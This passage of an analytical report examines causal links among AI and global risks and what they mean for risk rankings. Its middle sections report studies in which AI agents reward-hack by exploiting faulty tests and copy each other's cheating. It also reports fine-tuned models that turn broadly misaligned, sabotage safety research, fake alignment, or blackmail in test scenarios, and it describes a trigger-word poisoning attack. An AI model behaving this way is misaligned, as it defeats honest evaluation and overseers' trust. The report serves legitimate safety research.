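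The team fitted and compared the models on the same 13 years, so the comparison doesn't test how well the links predict later events. The model also gives a cascade that starts with a water supply crisis more than a 1% chance of lasting over eight centuries, which suggests that it is unreliable far beyond those years. To check the effect of errors in the likelihood scores, Szymanski and colleagues changed the scores randomly within one standard deviation, and the average number of active risks moved by at most 3%. They didn't vary the links or the historical data in this check. The team suggests collecting better historical records and modelling chronic risks, such as inequality, separately from sporadic ones.

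### Severity and connections in the 2026 survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by severity and maps the connections between them, but the two highlight different risks. Inequality is the most connected risk but ranks only seventh in severity over both two and ten years. Economic downturn is the second most connected but ranks 11th in severity over two years and 24th over ten. The most severe risk over two years is geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use sanctions, tariffs and similar tools against each other.

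In the survey behind the map, each respondent saw ten risks drawn at random and chose up to five others that each would be likely to trigger, so the answers give each link a direction. Of the 934 respondents, at most about 280 on average considered the consequences of any one risk. The map leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents named, so a link that 20% named would not appear.

The measure of connectedness then adds the links going into a risk to those coming out of it, which loses their direction and makes the measure a poor guide to action. Economic downturn might score highly because it triggers many other risks, in which case preventing downturns has wide benefits, or because many other risks trigger it, in which case a government may do better to work on those. The Forum describes inequality as fuelling other risks, but the combined total can't confirm that this is why it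 scores highly.

Adding the connections to the severity scores could also count the same damage twice, because someone who rates inequality as severe may already be thinking of the unrest it could cause. A similar overlap may explain why adverse outcomes of AI rank only 30th over two years, while misinformation ranks second and cyber insecurity sixth. Over ten years, adverse outcomes of AI rank fifth. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may see near-term AI risks as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, the severity ranking makes AI look minor because its effects are counted under other risks.

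### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents allow a much cleaner test than global risks do, because a researcher can give thousands of copies of a model the same task and change one thing the copies see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design, main measure and predictions before it began. Vaid studied reward hacking, which is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

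Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

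When Vaid added one accepted cheat to a record that had contained none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

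These comparisons establish cause and effect within the experiments because Vaid decided what each agent would see, and the agents in each comparison were copies of one model with the same problems and instructions. Assigning the record serves the same purpose as randomisation in a drug trial. It rules out the possibility that agents more inclined to cheat were also more likely to have cheating teammates.

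Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest, while the other 191 were free to choose. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

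The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker causal evidence than the results from planted records. Apart from the planted cheater, agents were not assigned cheating neighbours, and whether a neighbour cheated was itself an outcome of the experiment. Neighbours also shared influences on their behaviour, such as the problem they worked on. Some problems may tempt all agents to cheat more than others do, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

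The timing also suggests that copying wasn't the only cause of cheating. The planted cheater had six neighbours, or about 3% of the free agents in a network, so it probably didn't prompt all of the 11% who cheated in the first round. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and ran another experiment to find out why. Seeing honest teammates fail also caused cheating, since 14% of agents who saw six of them fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

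Warnings were part of the design, so their effect is easier to interpret. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better if it came before the cheat had been approved. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. A company that uses teams of agents could therefore reduce the spread of cheating by withholding approval until code passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

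It is less clear how often such cascades happen outside the laboratory. The first 14 experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested later, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The study also follows only one kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, from agent to agent. In a graph of risks, it would support an arrow from reward hacking back to itself, but not one to a different risk such as leaked health records.

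### Putting loops into an acyclic graph

Analysts calculate an acyclic graph in order, starting with the points that have no causes in the graph. A loop leaves them nowhere to start. The usual way to get a joint probability, which is to multiply each point's probability given its causes, also stops working. In the chatbot example, the probability of a fault is 0.28 with a hurried update and 0.10 without one. The probability of a hurried update is 0.525 with a fault and 0.05 without one. Multiplying them gives four results:

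| | Hurried update | No hurried update |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.28 × 0.525 = 0.147 | 0.10 × 0.475 = 0.0475 |
| No fault | 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

The four combinations cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.0855.

Splitting time into steps solves the problem because every arrow then points forward in time, which makes the graph acyclic. A fault in May depends on whether there was a hurried update in April, and a hurried update in May depends on whether there was a fault in April. If only outside causes operate in the first month, the probabilities are 0.10 for a fault and 0.05 for a hurried update. They rise to 0.109 and 0.0975 in the second month, then level off over the following months at about 0.119 and 0.107. These are close to the 0.122 and 0.111 from the linear equations, which are slightly too high because of the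 double counting.

Dividing a year into monthly steps makes the graph bigger, turning two points into 24. It also assumes that a month is the right length for a step. A company that repairs faults within a day could go round the loop several times in a month, and a monthly model would miss this. Analysts therefore have to know how long each effect takes, as well as how strong it is.

The model of Szymanski and colleagues works this way, since the state of the 50 risks in one month depends only on their state the month before. A follow-up, *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control*, adds a term for interventions at each step, so that analysts can calculate the effect of acting on particular risks. System dynamics models, common in public health, start from a diagram with loops and add data and equations. *Viewing the global health system as a complex adaptive system* gives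 the example of simulating how a change in funding affects vaccine stocks over time.

Another approach is to keep the loop and solve all its equations together, as the banking model does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that their equations always have a solution and that it is nearly always the only one. In their exception, two banks owe each other the same amount, and each has just enough cash for its senior creditors. If both pay, the debts cancel out, but if each waits for the other, both default although both are solvent. The links are identical in the two cases, so even a complete and correct graph wouldn't show which one will happen.

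### Races and the concentration of power

Two feedback loops often come up in discussions of AI risk, both supported by argument rather than measurement. The first is competition between developers. Uuk and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which companies or governments put competitiveness ahead of safety. One developer shortens its testing to release a product sooner, a rival does the same to keep up, and the first comes under pressure to shorten its testing again.

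Whether such a race would stop by itself depends on how strongly each developer responds to the other. Suppose two developers each test for six weeks, and one cuts a week for its own reasons. If each then cuts half a week for every week the other cuts, the first cuts a total of 1.3 weeks and the second 0.7. If each cuts 0.9 weeks for every week the other cuts, the totals are 5.3 and 4.7 weeks, and the first developer has less than a week of testing left. The diagram and the argument for drawing it are the same in both cases.

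The second loop involves the concentration of military, economic or political power in those who control AI, which is one of the categories used by Uuk and colleagues. A leading developer could plausibly earn more, buy more computing power, build better models and so attract more customers. There is no agreement on whether concentrated power makes rushed testing more or less likely, so the sign of that arrow in a causal graph is unsettled. With fewer serious rivals in the race, the leader might feel able to test for longer, but it might also have enough political influence to avoid rules that require testing.

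Researchers could estimate how strongly developers in a race respond to each other by comparing the length of each developer's model testing with its rivals' release dates. They would have to rule out shared causes, because a fall in investment could push every developer to release early even if none was reacting to the others.

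## Experiments on whether one AI harm brings others with it

Vaid's experiments followed one kind of misconduct, cheating, from agent to agent. Other researchers have tested whether one kind of misconduct leads to others within a single model. They trained a model to adopt or drop one behaviour, then measured its other behaviours.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*,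 2026). One training run thus produced insecure code, hateful speech and dangerous medical advice, which a list of risks would probably put under three separate headings.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control is more informative because its answers contained the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only when writing the code implies bad intentions towards the user.

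The effect doesn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI that fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When good and bad data were mixed, some misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only once three quarters of the data was insecure. A company that fine-tuned its medical chatbot on answers full of dosing errors might therefore also cause it to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to medicine.

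The share of harmful answers depends heavily on how the tester asks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were harmful. When they added an instruction to answer in a Python template, 25% were harmful. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% without the template and 43% with it.

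The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, a fifth of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of these were for fish. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. Models trained on the control dataset of legitimate requests also gave some harmful answers when the questions were worded like the training requests. GPT-4.1 did so 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.3%.

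An arrow from this kind of training to wider misconduct is still correct, because the training only has to affect misconduct under at least one setting of the other variables. But any single number for the size of that effect is an average over the questions the testers happened to choose.

### A shared cause inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most on the test questions. Then they steered the model with each feature by strengthening or weakening it while the model ran.

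Ten features most strongly controlled misconduct. The most powerful, which the team named "toxic persona", is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with four models whose weights are public. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

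Wang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including nasty ones. A nasty character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. If this is right, the model's insecure code and hateful speech share a cause, rather than the code causing the speech, so a filter that blocked the insecure code would not reduce the hateful speech.

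Retraining experiments give some support for this. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. But after longer training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code, the original fault, more often than the one retrained on secure code, even though its wider misconduct had largely gone.

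*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) points to a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training may still matter in some cases. When the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it.

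### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Developers rarely set out to train a model on insecure code, but models often learn reward hacking during ordinary training. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose tests the models could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

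The study's most useful result for drawing a causal graph came from changing the training instructions. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They measured misconduct in three ways: conversations with an automated auditor, an invented scenario in which the model could blackmail someone, and another in which it could frame a colleague. By the end of training, the cheating rate was close to 100%. The cheating models' average misconduct scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. Models trained with the changed instructions also cheated, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that had never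 learned to cheat.

In these experiments, wider misconduct appeared when a model learned to cheat and its instructions did not present cheating as acceptable. A causal graph therefore needs to include the instructions as well as the cheating and the wider misconduct. An arrow from cheating to wider misconduct alone would suggest that a developer has to reduce the cheating to prevent the rest, when changing what the model is told about cheating can also work.

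The instructions blocked the spread of misconduct, but the same message did not when the model learned it from training documents. Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and kept doing so when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of any cheating model trained without the documents. Part of this gap existed before the cheating began, because the documents alone had made blackmail more common, but the cheating models trained on the documents still scored worse when the team left out the blackmail scenario.

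Other teams' results are mixed. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on other models. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misconduct as well as prevent it. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When that instruction appeared later, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful, or 22% if the training answers had come from a different model.

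### Defences that raise or lower other risks

Safety measures can have side effects too, and researchers have studied these most systematically in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how seven defences affect eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. They list 14 of the 56 combinations as unexplored. For some of the others they reasoned by analogy, because they found no direct tests of how watermarking a model affects four privacy risks.

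One of the defences is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. This makes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether somebody's record was in the training data, harder. But it also tends to widen the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups. Another defence, adversarial training, trains a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool, but this makes membership inference easier. A hospital that protected its scan-reading model against tampering in this way could make it easier for outsiders to find out whether a particular person had been a patient.

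Duddu and colleagues suggest that two things drive these side effects. One is overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. The other is memorisation, which concerns a single record:

memorisation = P(correct answer if training includes the record) − P(correct answer if training leaves it out)

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with a rare disease correctly 90% of the time if it trained on that patient's record, and 20% of the time if it did not. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.7, and an attacker has a good chance of telling that the record was in the training data.

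They then break these drivers down into factors such as the size of the training set, the size of the model and how differently the model treats different groups. To predict a side effect that hasn't been studied, an analyst looks for a factor linked to both the defence and the risk. If the defence raises the factor and the risk rises with it, the analyst expects the defence to make the risk worse. If the risk falls as the factor rises, the analyst expects the defence to reduce the risk. When several factors disagree, an expert decides which one matters most.

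This procedure resembles following arrows through a causal graph, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "suggests correlation and not causation". Correlations can't be chained in the same way. If a defence correlates at 0.6 with a factor, and the factor correlates at 0.6 with a risk, the defence's correlation with the risk could be anything from −0.28 to 1. The analyst could therefore predict the wrong direction even if both correlations were measured perfectly.

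They tested two of their predictions on census data, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

- **Fairness and data reconstruction:** They trained the model to treat people of different races and sexes alike, expecting this to make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct their records. The attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. The benefit disappeared when the model used 20 or 30 facts about each person instead of 10.
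- **Explanations and group proportions:** They expected that explaining the model's predictions would help an attacker learn about the make-up of the training data. With one type of explanation, the attacker could tell data with 50% women from data with 10% women 81% of the time when the model used 15 facts about each person. With 35 facts, the attacker did no better than guessing.

Both results went in the predicted direction, but guessing "up" or "down" at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The second test also compared the attacker with random guessing, not with an attacker who sees only the predictions. It therefore shows that explanations can reveal the proportion of women, but not how much publishing the explanations adds to the risk.

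*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) introduces a software library that makes such tests easier by running many attacks and defences in a common format, and uses it to measure three more combinations. The 2023 framework had tentatively suggested that adversarial training might make it harder to infer a person's race or sex. On census data, it instead made these inferences about 2 percentage points more accurate, a change the researchers consider negligible. On photographs of faces, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting and fell back to 68% at a stronger one. Removing unusual records from the training data had no meaningful effect on how easily an attacker could copy the model. Adversarial training may have made copying easier, but the pattern differed between datasets.

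Their clearest result comes from a three-billion-parameter language model that sorted sentences into positive and negative. An attacker adds training sentences that pair a trigger word with a false label, so that the model later gives that label whenever the word appears. The team tested whether differential privacy would stop this attack, even though it is not designed to.

| Poisoned sentences, out of 67,349 | Attack success without differential privacy | Attack success with strict differential privacy |
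|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% |

Differential privacy appears to almost eliminate the risk in tests with 67 poisoned sentences, but to do nothing in tests with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that the method limits the influence of each record, so its protection weakens when thousands of records influence the model in the same way. Earlier studies of smaller models found cases where differential privacy made poisoning easier. An arrow between this defence and this risk would need a note about the size of the attack, which is a property of neither the defence nor the model.

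### Good behaviour that does not spread

Good behaviour may also spread widely from narrow training, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on the training. The researchers worked on older Claude models, which sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

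Training worked better on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. With only 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model matched the test result that had taken about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it also did better in the audits. The quality of the answers was critical. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct was 19%. Training on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

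These results make it difficult to draw a causal arrow from blackmail to other misconduct. Two methods reduced misconduct on the test by the same amount, yet only one improved behaviour elsewhere. Training doesn't isolate one cause, because it changes the network that produces all of a model's behaviour. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a particular kind of training affects several behaviours, but much weaker evidence that one behaviour affects another.

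Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a developer's general judgement, not a measured rate. It is unclear how long improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements they produced survived later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported in August 2026 on automated attempts to fix ten alignment failures, but had not tested whether the gains would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

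The quick repairs by Wang and colleagues don't contradict this. They undid a fault the researchers had just introduced, which may be far easier than teaching the model something new.

### Which of these links belong in a taxonomy

The best-supported general link is that training a model on one kind of misconduct can lead to other kinds. Several teams have found this in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, using training on insecure code, bad advice or tests that a model can cheat. A taxonomy could reasonably include the link as a possibility, but it should not give it a fixed strength, because the rate of other misconduct in a single model ranged from almost nothing to 25% depending on the format of the answer. The link should also start from the training, not from the insecure code or bad advice that the model produces.

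The entry for the narrower link from reward hacking to wider misconduct should be more cautious. It should include the training instructions as a third point and note that changing them did not help in every replication. The side effects of defences can vary even in direction, so most should be recorded for a particular system, along with the dataset, settings and type of attack. Models from different companies share errors, which gives some reason to expect similar links across models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded very differently to the same control dataset.

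Any entry also needs a date, because many of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and developers now train against some of the failures the experiments revealed. A developer can check whether the link from reward hacking still holds in a newer model by repeating Jose and Stastny's experiment, since their training tasks are public and each run took only 24 steps.

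## Whether causal structure changes which risks come first

A well-supported causal link between risks may not change priorities. One way to find out when it would is to take a ranking that experts made without recording any links and see how adding them could change the order.

### A ranking of 24 risks by 272 experts

The largest ranking of this kind comes from a Delphi study, a multi-round survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all of them.

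For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels ran from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), which meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, one of the two research groups behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

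They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | Probability with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
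| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

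The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The choice of score matters more. AI misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above that of false information, but it missed the top five because its average severity was lower. A funder who cared only about catastrophes would therefore rank the risks differently, even without causal information.

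Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk rather than forecasting. They cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The intervals in the table measure uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so they would be no wider if the whole panel were too pessimistic.

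The survey's severity scale also causes problems, because losses that build up slowly can count as a "catastrophe" even without a single disaster. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. Another wrote that AI scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years.

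### What the separate probabilities leave open

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the 18 risks at 10% or more that at least one catastrophe is almost certain, because the joint probability "was not assessed" and the outcomes are likely correlated. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), reports the researchers' advice not to combine the figures into one, since the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

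The separate figures are compatible with a very wide range of joint probabilities. Suppose that 18 risks have a probability of exactly 10% and the other six have 5%. If they are independent, then

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89

If the catastrophes instead nest perfectly, so that a less likely one happens only when all the more likely ones do, the probability of at least one is that of the most likely, which the panel put at 21.5%. If they tend to exclude each other, it could be as high as 100%, because the 24 probabilities add up to more than that. These figures show how much the probability depends on how the catastrophes are related, which the experts did not estimate, and none of them is a forecast.

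A shared cause produces something in between. For example, the 18 risks at 10% might each have a 30% probability under some condition, such as an intense race between developers, and about a 1.4% probability without it. If the condition has a 30% chance of occurring, the overall probability of each risk is still 10%, and the average number of catastrophes among them is still 1.8.

| | Independent risks | Risks with the shared cause |
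|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 85% | 46% |
| Five or more catastrophes | 3% | 20% |

The shared cause makes it much more likely that no catastrophes happen, but it also makes five or more about seven times as likely. A government deciding how many emergencies to prepare for at once would need to know which column was closer to the truth, and it could not learn this from the list of 24 probabilities, which is identical for both.

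Analysts can't recover the missing information by checking which experts gave high scores to which risks. Experts who gave high probabilities to both cyberattacks and unemployment might just be pessimists, so their scores would not show that the two tend to happen together.

The reason risks are correlated might change their order on the list, though their joint probability alone does not. If one condition makes many catastrophes more likely, removing that condition could do more good than preventing any single catastrophe.

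### Causes ranked beside harms

Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, may be such a condition in the Delphi ranking. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Yet it appears in the same ranking as weapons and false information, both of which it could make worse.

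The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk, which left experts to decide whether to count harm that comes about through other risks on the list. The written comments that Saeri and colleagues published show that experts handled this differently. One expert changed the scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that severe scenarios "can be traced back" to it. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as racing and unsafe deployment. But one expert gave lack of transparency a low score because its effects were "better captured by follow-on risks".

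Experts probably counted some harms twice. When rating competitive dynamics, one expert cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, reasoning that competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. Another cited suicides among people who depend on chatbots when rating loss of human agency. Either choice is reasonable, but the same death could then raise the scores of two risks.

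The published comments are a selection, so they don't show how many experts followed each practice. Competitive dynamics might have ranked near the bottom if all the experts had counted only direct harm, or first if they had all counted everything it leads to. So its 16.6% is hard to compare with the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

The mitigation scenario doesn't show whether causal structure changes which risks come first, because it assumes that governments and companies act on all the risks at once. In that scenario, the probability for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the probabilities for dangerous capabilities and weapons each fell to 12%. Much of the improvement in the last two may come from a slower race or from better safeguards. Separating these explanations would have required a survey question about what happens when only the race changes.

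### An example where the order reverses

An invented example shows how adding causal links can change a ranking. A regulator is concerned about three harms that would each cost $100 million. Two of them, false medical advice and leaked health records, are more likely when companies rush the release of their chatbots. Rushing doesn't affect the likelihood of the third, fraud with cloned voices.

There is a 30% chance of a rushed release. It raises the probability of false advice from 2% to 20%, and it does the same for leaked records. The overall probability of each is

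0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

so each has an expected cost of $7.4 million. Fraud has a probability of 10% and an expected cost of $10 million. A flat list of the three harms puts fraud first.

Suppose the regulator can pay for only one project, and all projects cost the same. Eliminating fraud saves $10 million. Preventing rushed releases lowers the other two harms to 2% each, which saves $5.4 million on each, or $10.8 million in total. Preventing rushed releases is therefore the better project, even though fraud costs more than either of the harms they cause.

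The reversal depends on the strength of the links. If p is the probability of each harm after a rushed release, preventing rushed releases saves more than eliminating fraud when

2 × 100 × 0.3 × (p − 0.02) > 10

which means that p must be above about 0.187. The example uses 0.20, so a fairly small error in p would put fraud back in first place. The other margins are narrow too. Fraud also comes first if the chance of a rushed release is below 28%, if the project against rushing costs over 8% more than the one against fraud, or if it prevents only nine in ten rushed releases.

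The result depends less on exact numbers when the cause leads to more harms. If rushed releases also made cyberattacks more likely by the same amount, preventing rushed releases would save $16.2 million, and none of these small changes would put fraud first. Moving a shared cause up the list takes fairly accurate numbers if it has one or two effects, but rough estimates may be enough to put a cause with ten effects first.

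### Double counting

A flat list could also rank rushed release first if the regulator added it as a fourth entry with a score of $10.8 million. But someone would need to know the causal links to calculate that score. They would also have to decide whether to count all the harms that follow rushed releases, which cost $12 million on average, or only the harms that rushing causes. The second figure is $10.8 million, because $1.2 million of the harm would have happened even with careful testing.

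The four scores then add up to $35.6 million, although the expected cost of all three harms is $24.8 million. The extra $10.8 million appears once under rushed release and again under the harms that rushed release causes. An insurer who added up the list would overestimate the total by 44%.

Double counting can also distort a budget. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO's general risk standard advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. On the four-entry list, rushed release, false advice and leaked records would together get 72% of the money, although the two harms account for only 60% of the expected cost. The distortion grows as a list includes more intermediate steps as separate entries.

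Shares of blame can add up to more than 100% even when they are calculated correctly. Suppose a child is injured only if a chatbot gives a false dose and the medicine's label also lacks a warning. If there are 100 such injuries a year, correcting the chatbot would prevent all 100, and so would adding the warning. If a cause's share of blame is the percentage of injuries that removing it would prevent, each cause has a share of 100%. The shares add up to 200%, but fixing both causes would still prevent only 100 injuries.

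The opposite happens when either cause is enough on its own. Suppose a wrong dose or a misleading label is each enough to injure a child, and both are always present. Fixing only one prevents no injuries, so each cause gets a share of 0%, and a ranking by injuries prevented puts both at the bottom. Fixing both would prevent every injury, but no score for a single cause can show this.

### Choosing a set of projects

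A regulator with money for several projects needs the best set, which may not be the top few in a ranking. The table compares the savings, in millions of dollars, from three ways of choosing projects in the chatbot example, assuming that each direct project eliminates its harm completely.

| Projects | Top of the list of harms | Top of the list with the cause included | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
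| One | Fraud: 10.0 | Rushed release: 10.8 | Rushed release: 10.8 |
| Two | Fraud, false advice: 17.4 | Rushed release, fraud: 20.8 | Rushed release, fraud: 20.8 |
| Three | All three harms: 24.8 | Rushed release, fraud, false advice: 22.8 | All three harms: 24.8 |

Preventing rushed releases is the best single project and belongs to the best pair, but it isn't in the best set of three. With three projects, the regulator can eliminate every harm directly, so acting on the cause adds nothing. No fixed order of priorities therefore gives the right answer for all three budgets. Recalculating the scores after each choice doesn't help, because the regulator has already chosen to prevent rushed releases.

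The flat list does worst when the regulator can fund two projects but gives the best answer when it can fund three. It is therefore most likely to mislead a regulator whose budget covers only some of the harms, and a limited budget is the usual reason for making a ranking.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes a related argument about the common practice of scoring projects and funding them from the top down until the money runs out. Cox argues that this fails to maximise the projects' benefits when those benefits are uncertain and correlated. The criticism covers scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards, software vulnerabilities and business risks.

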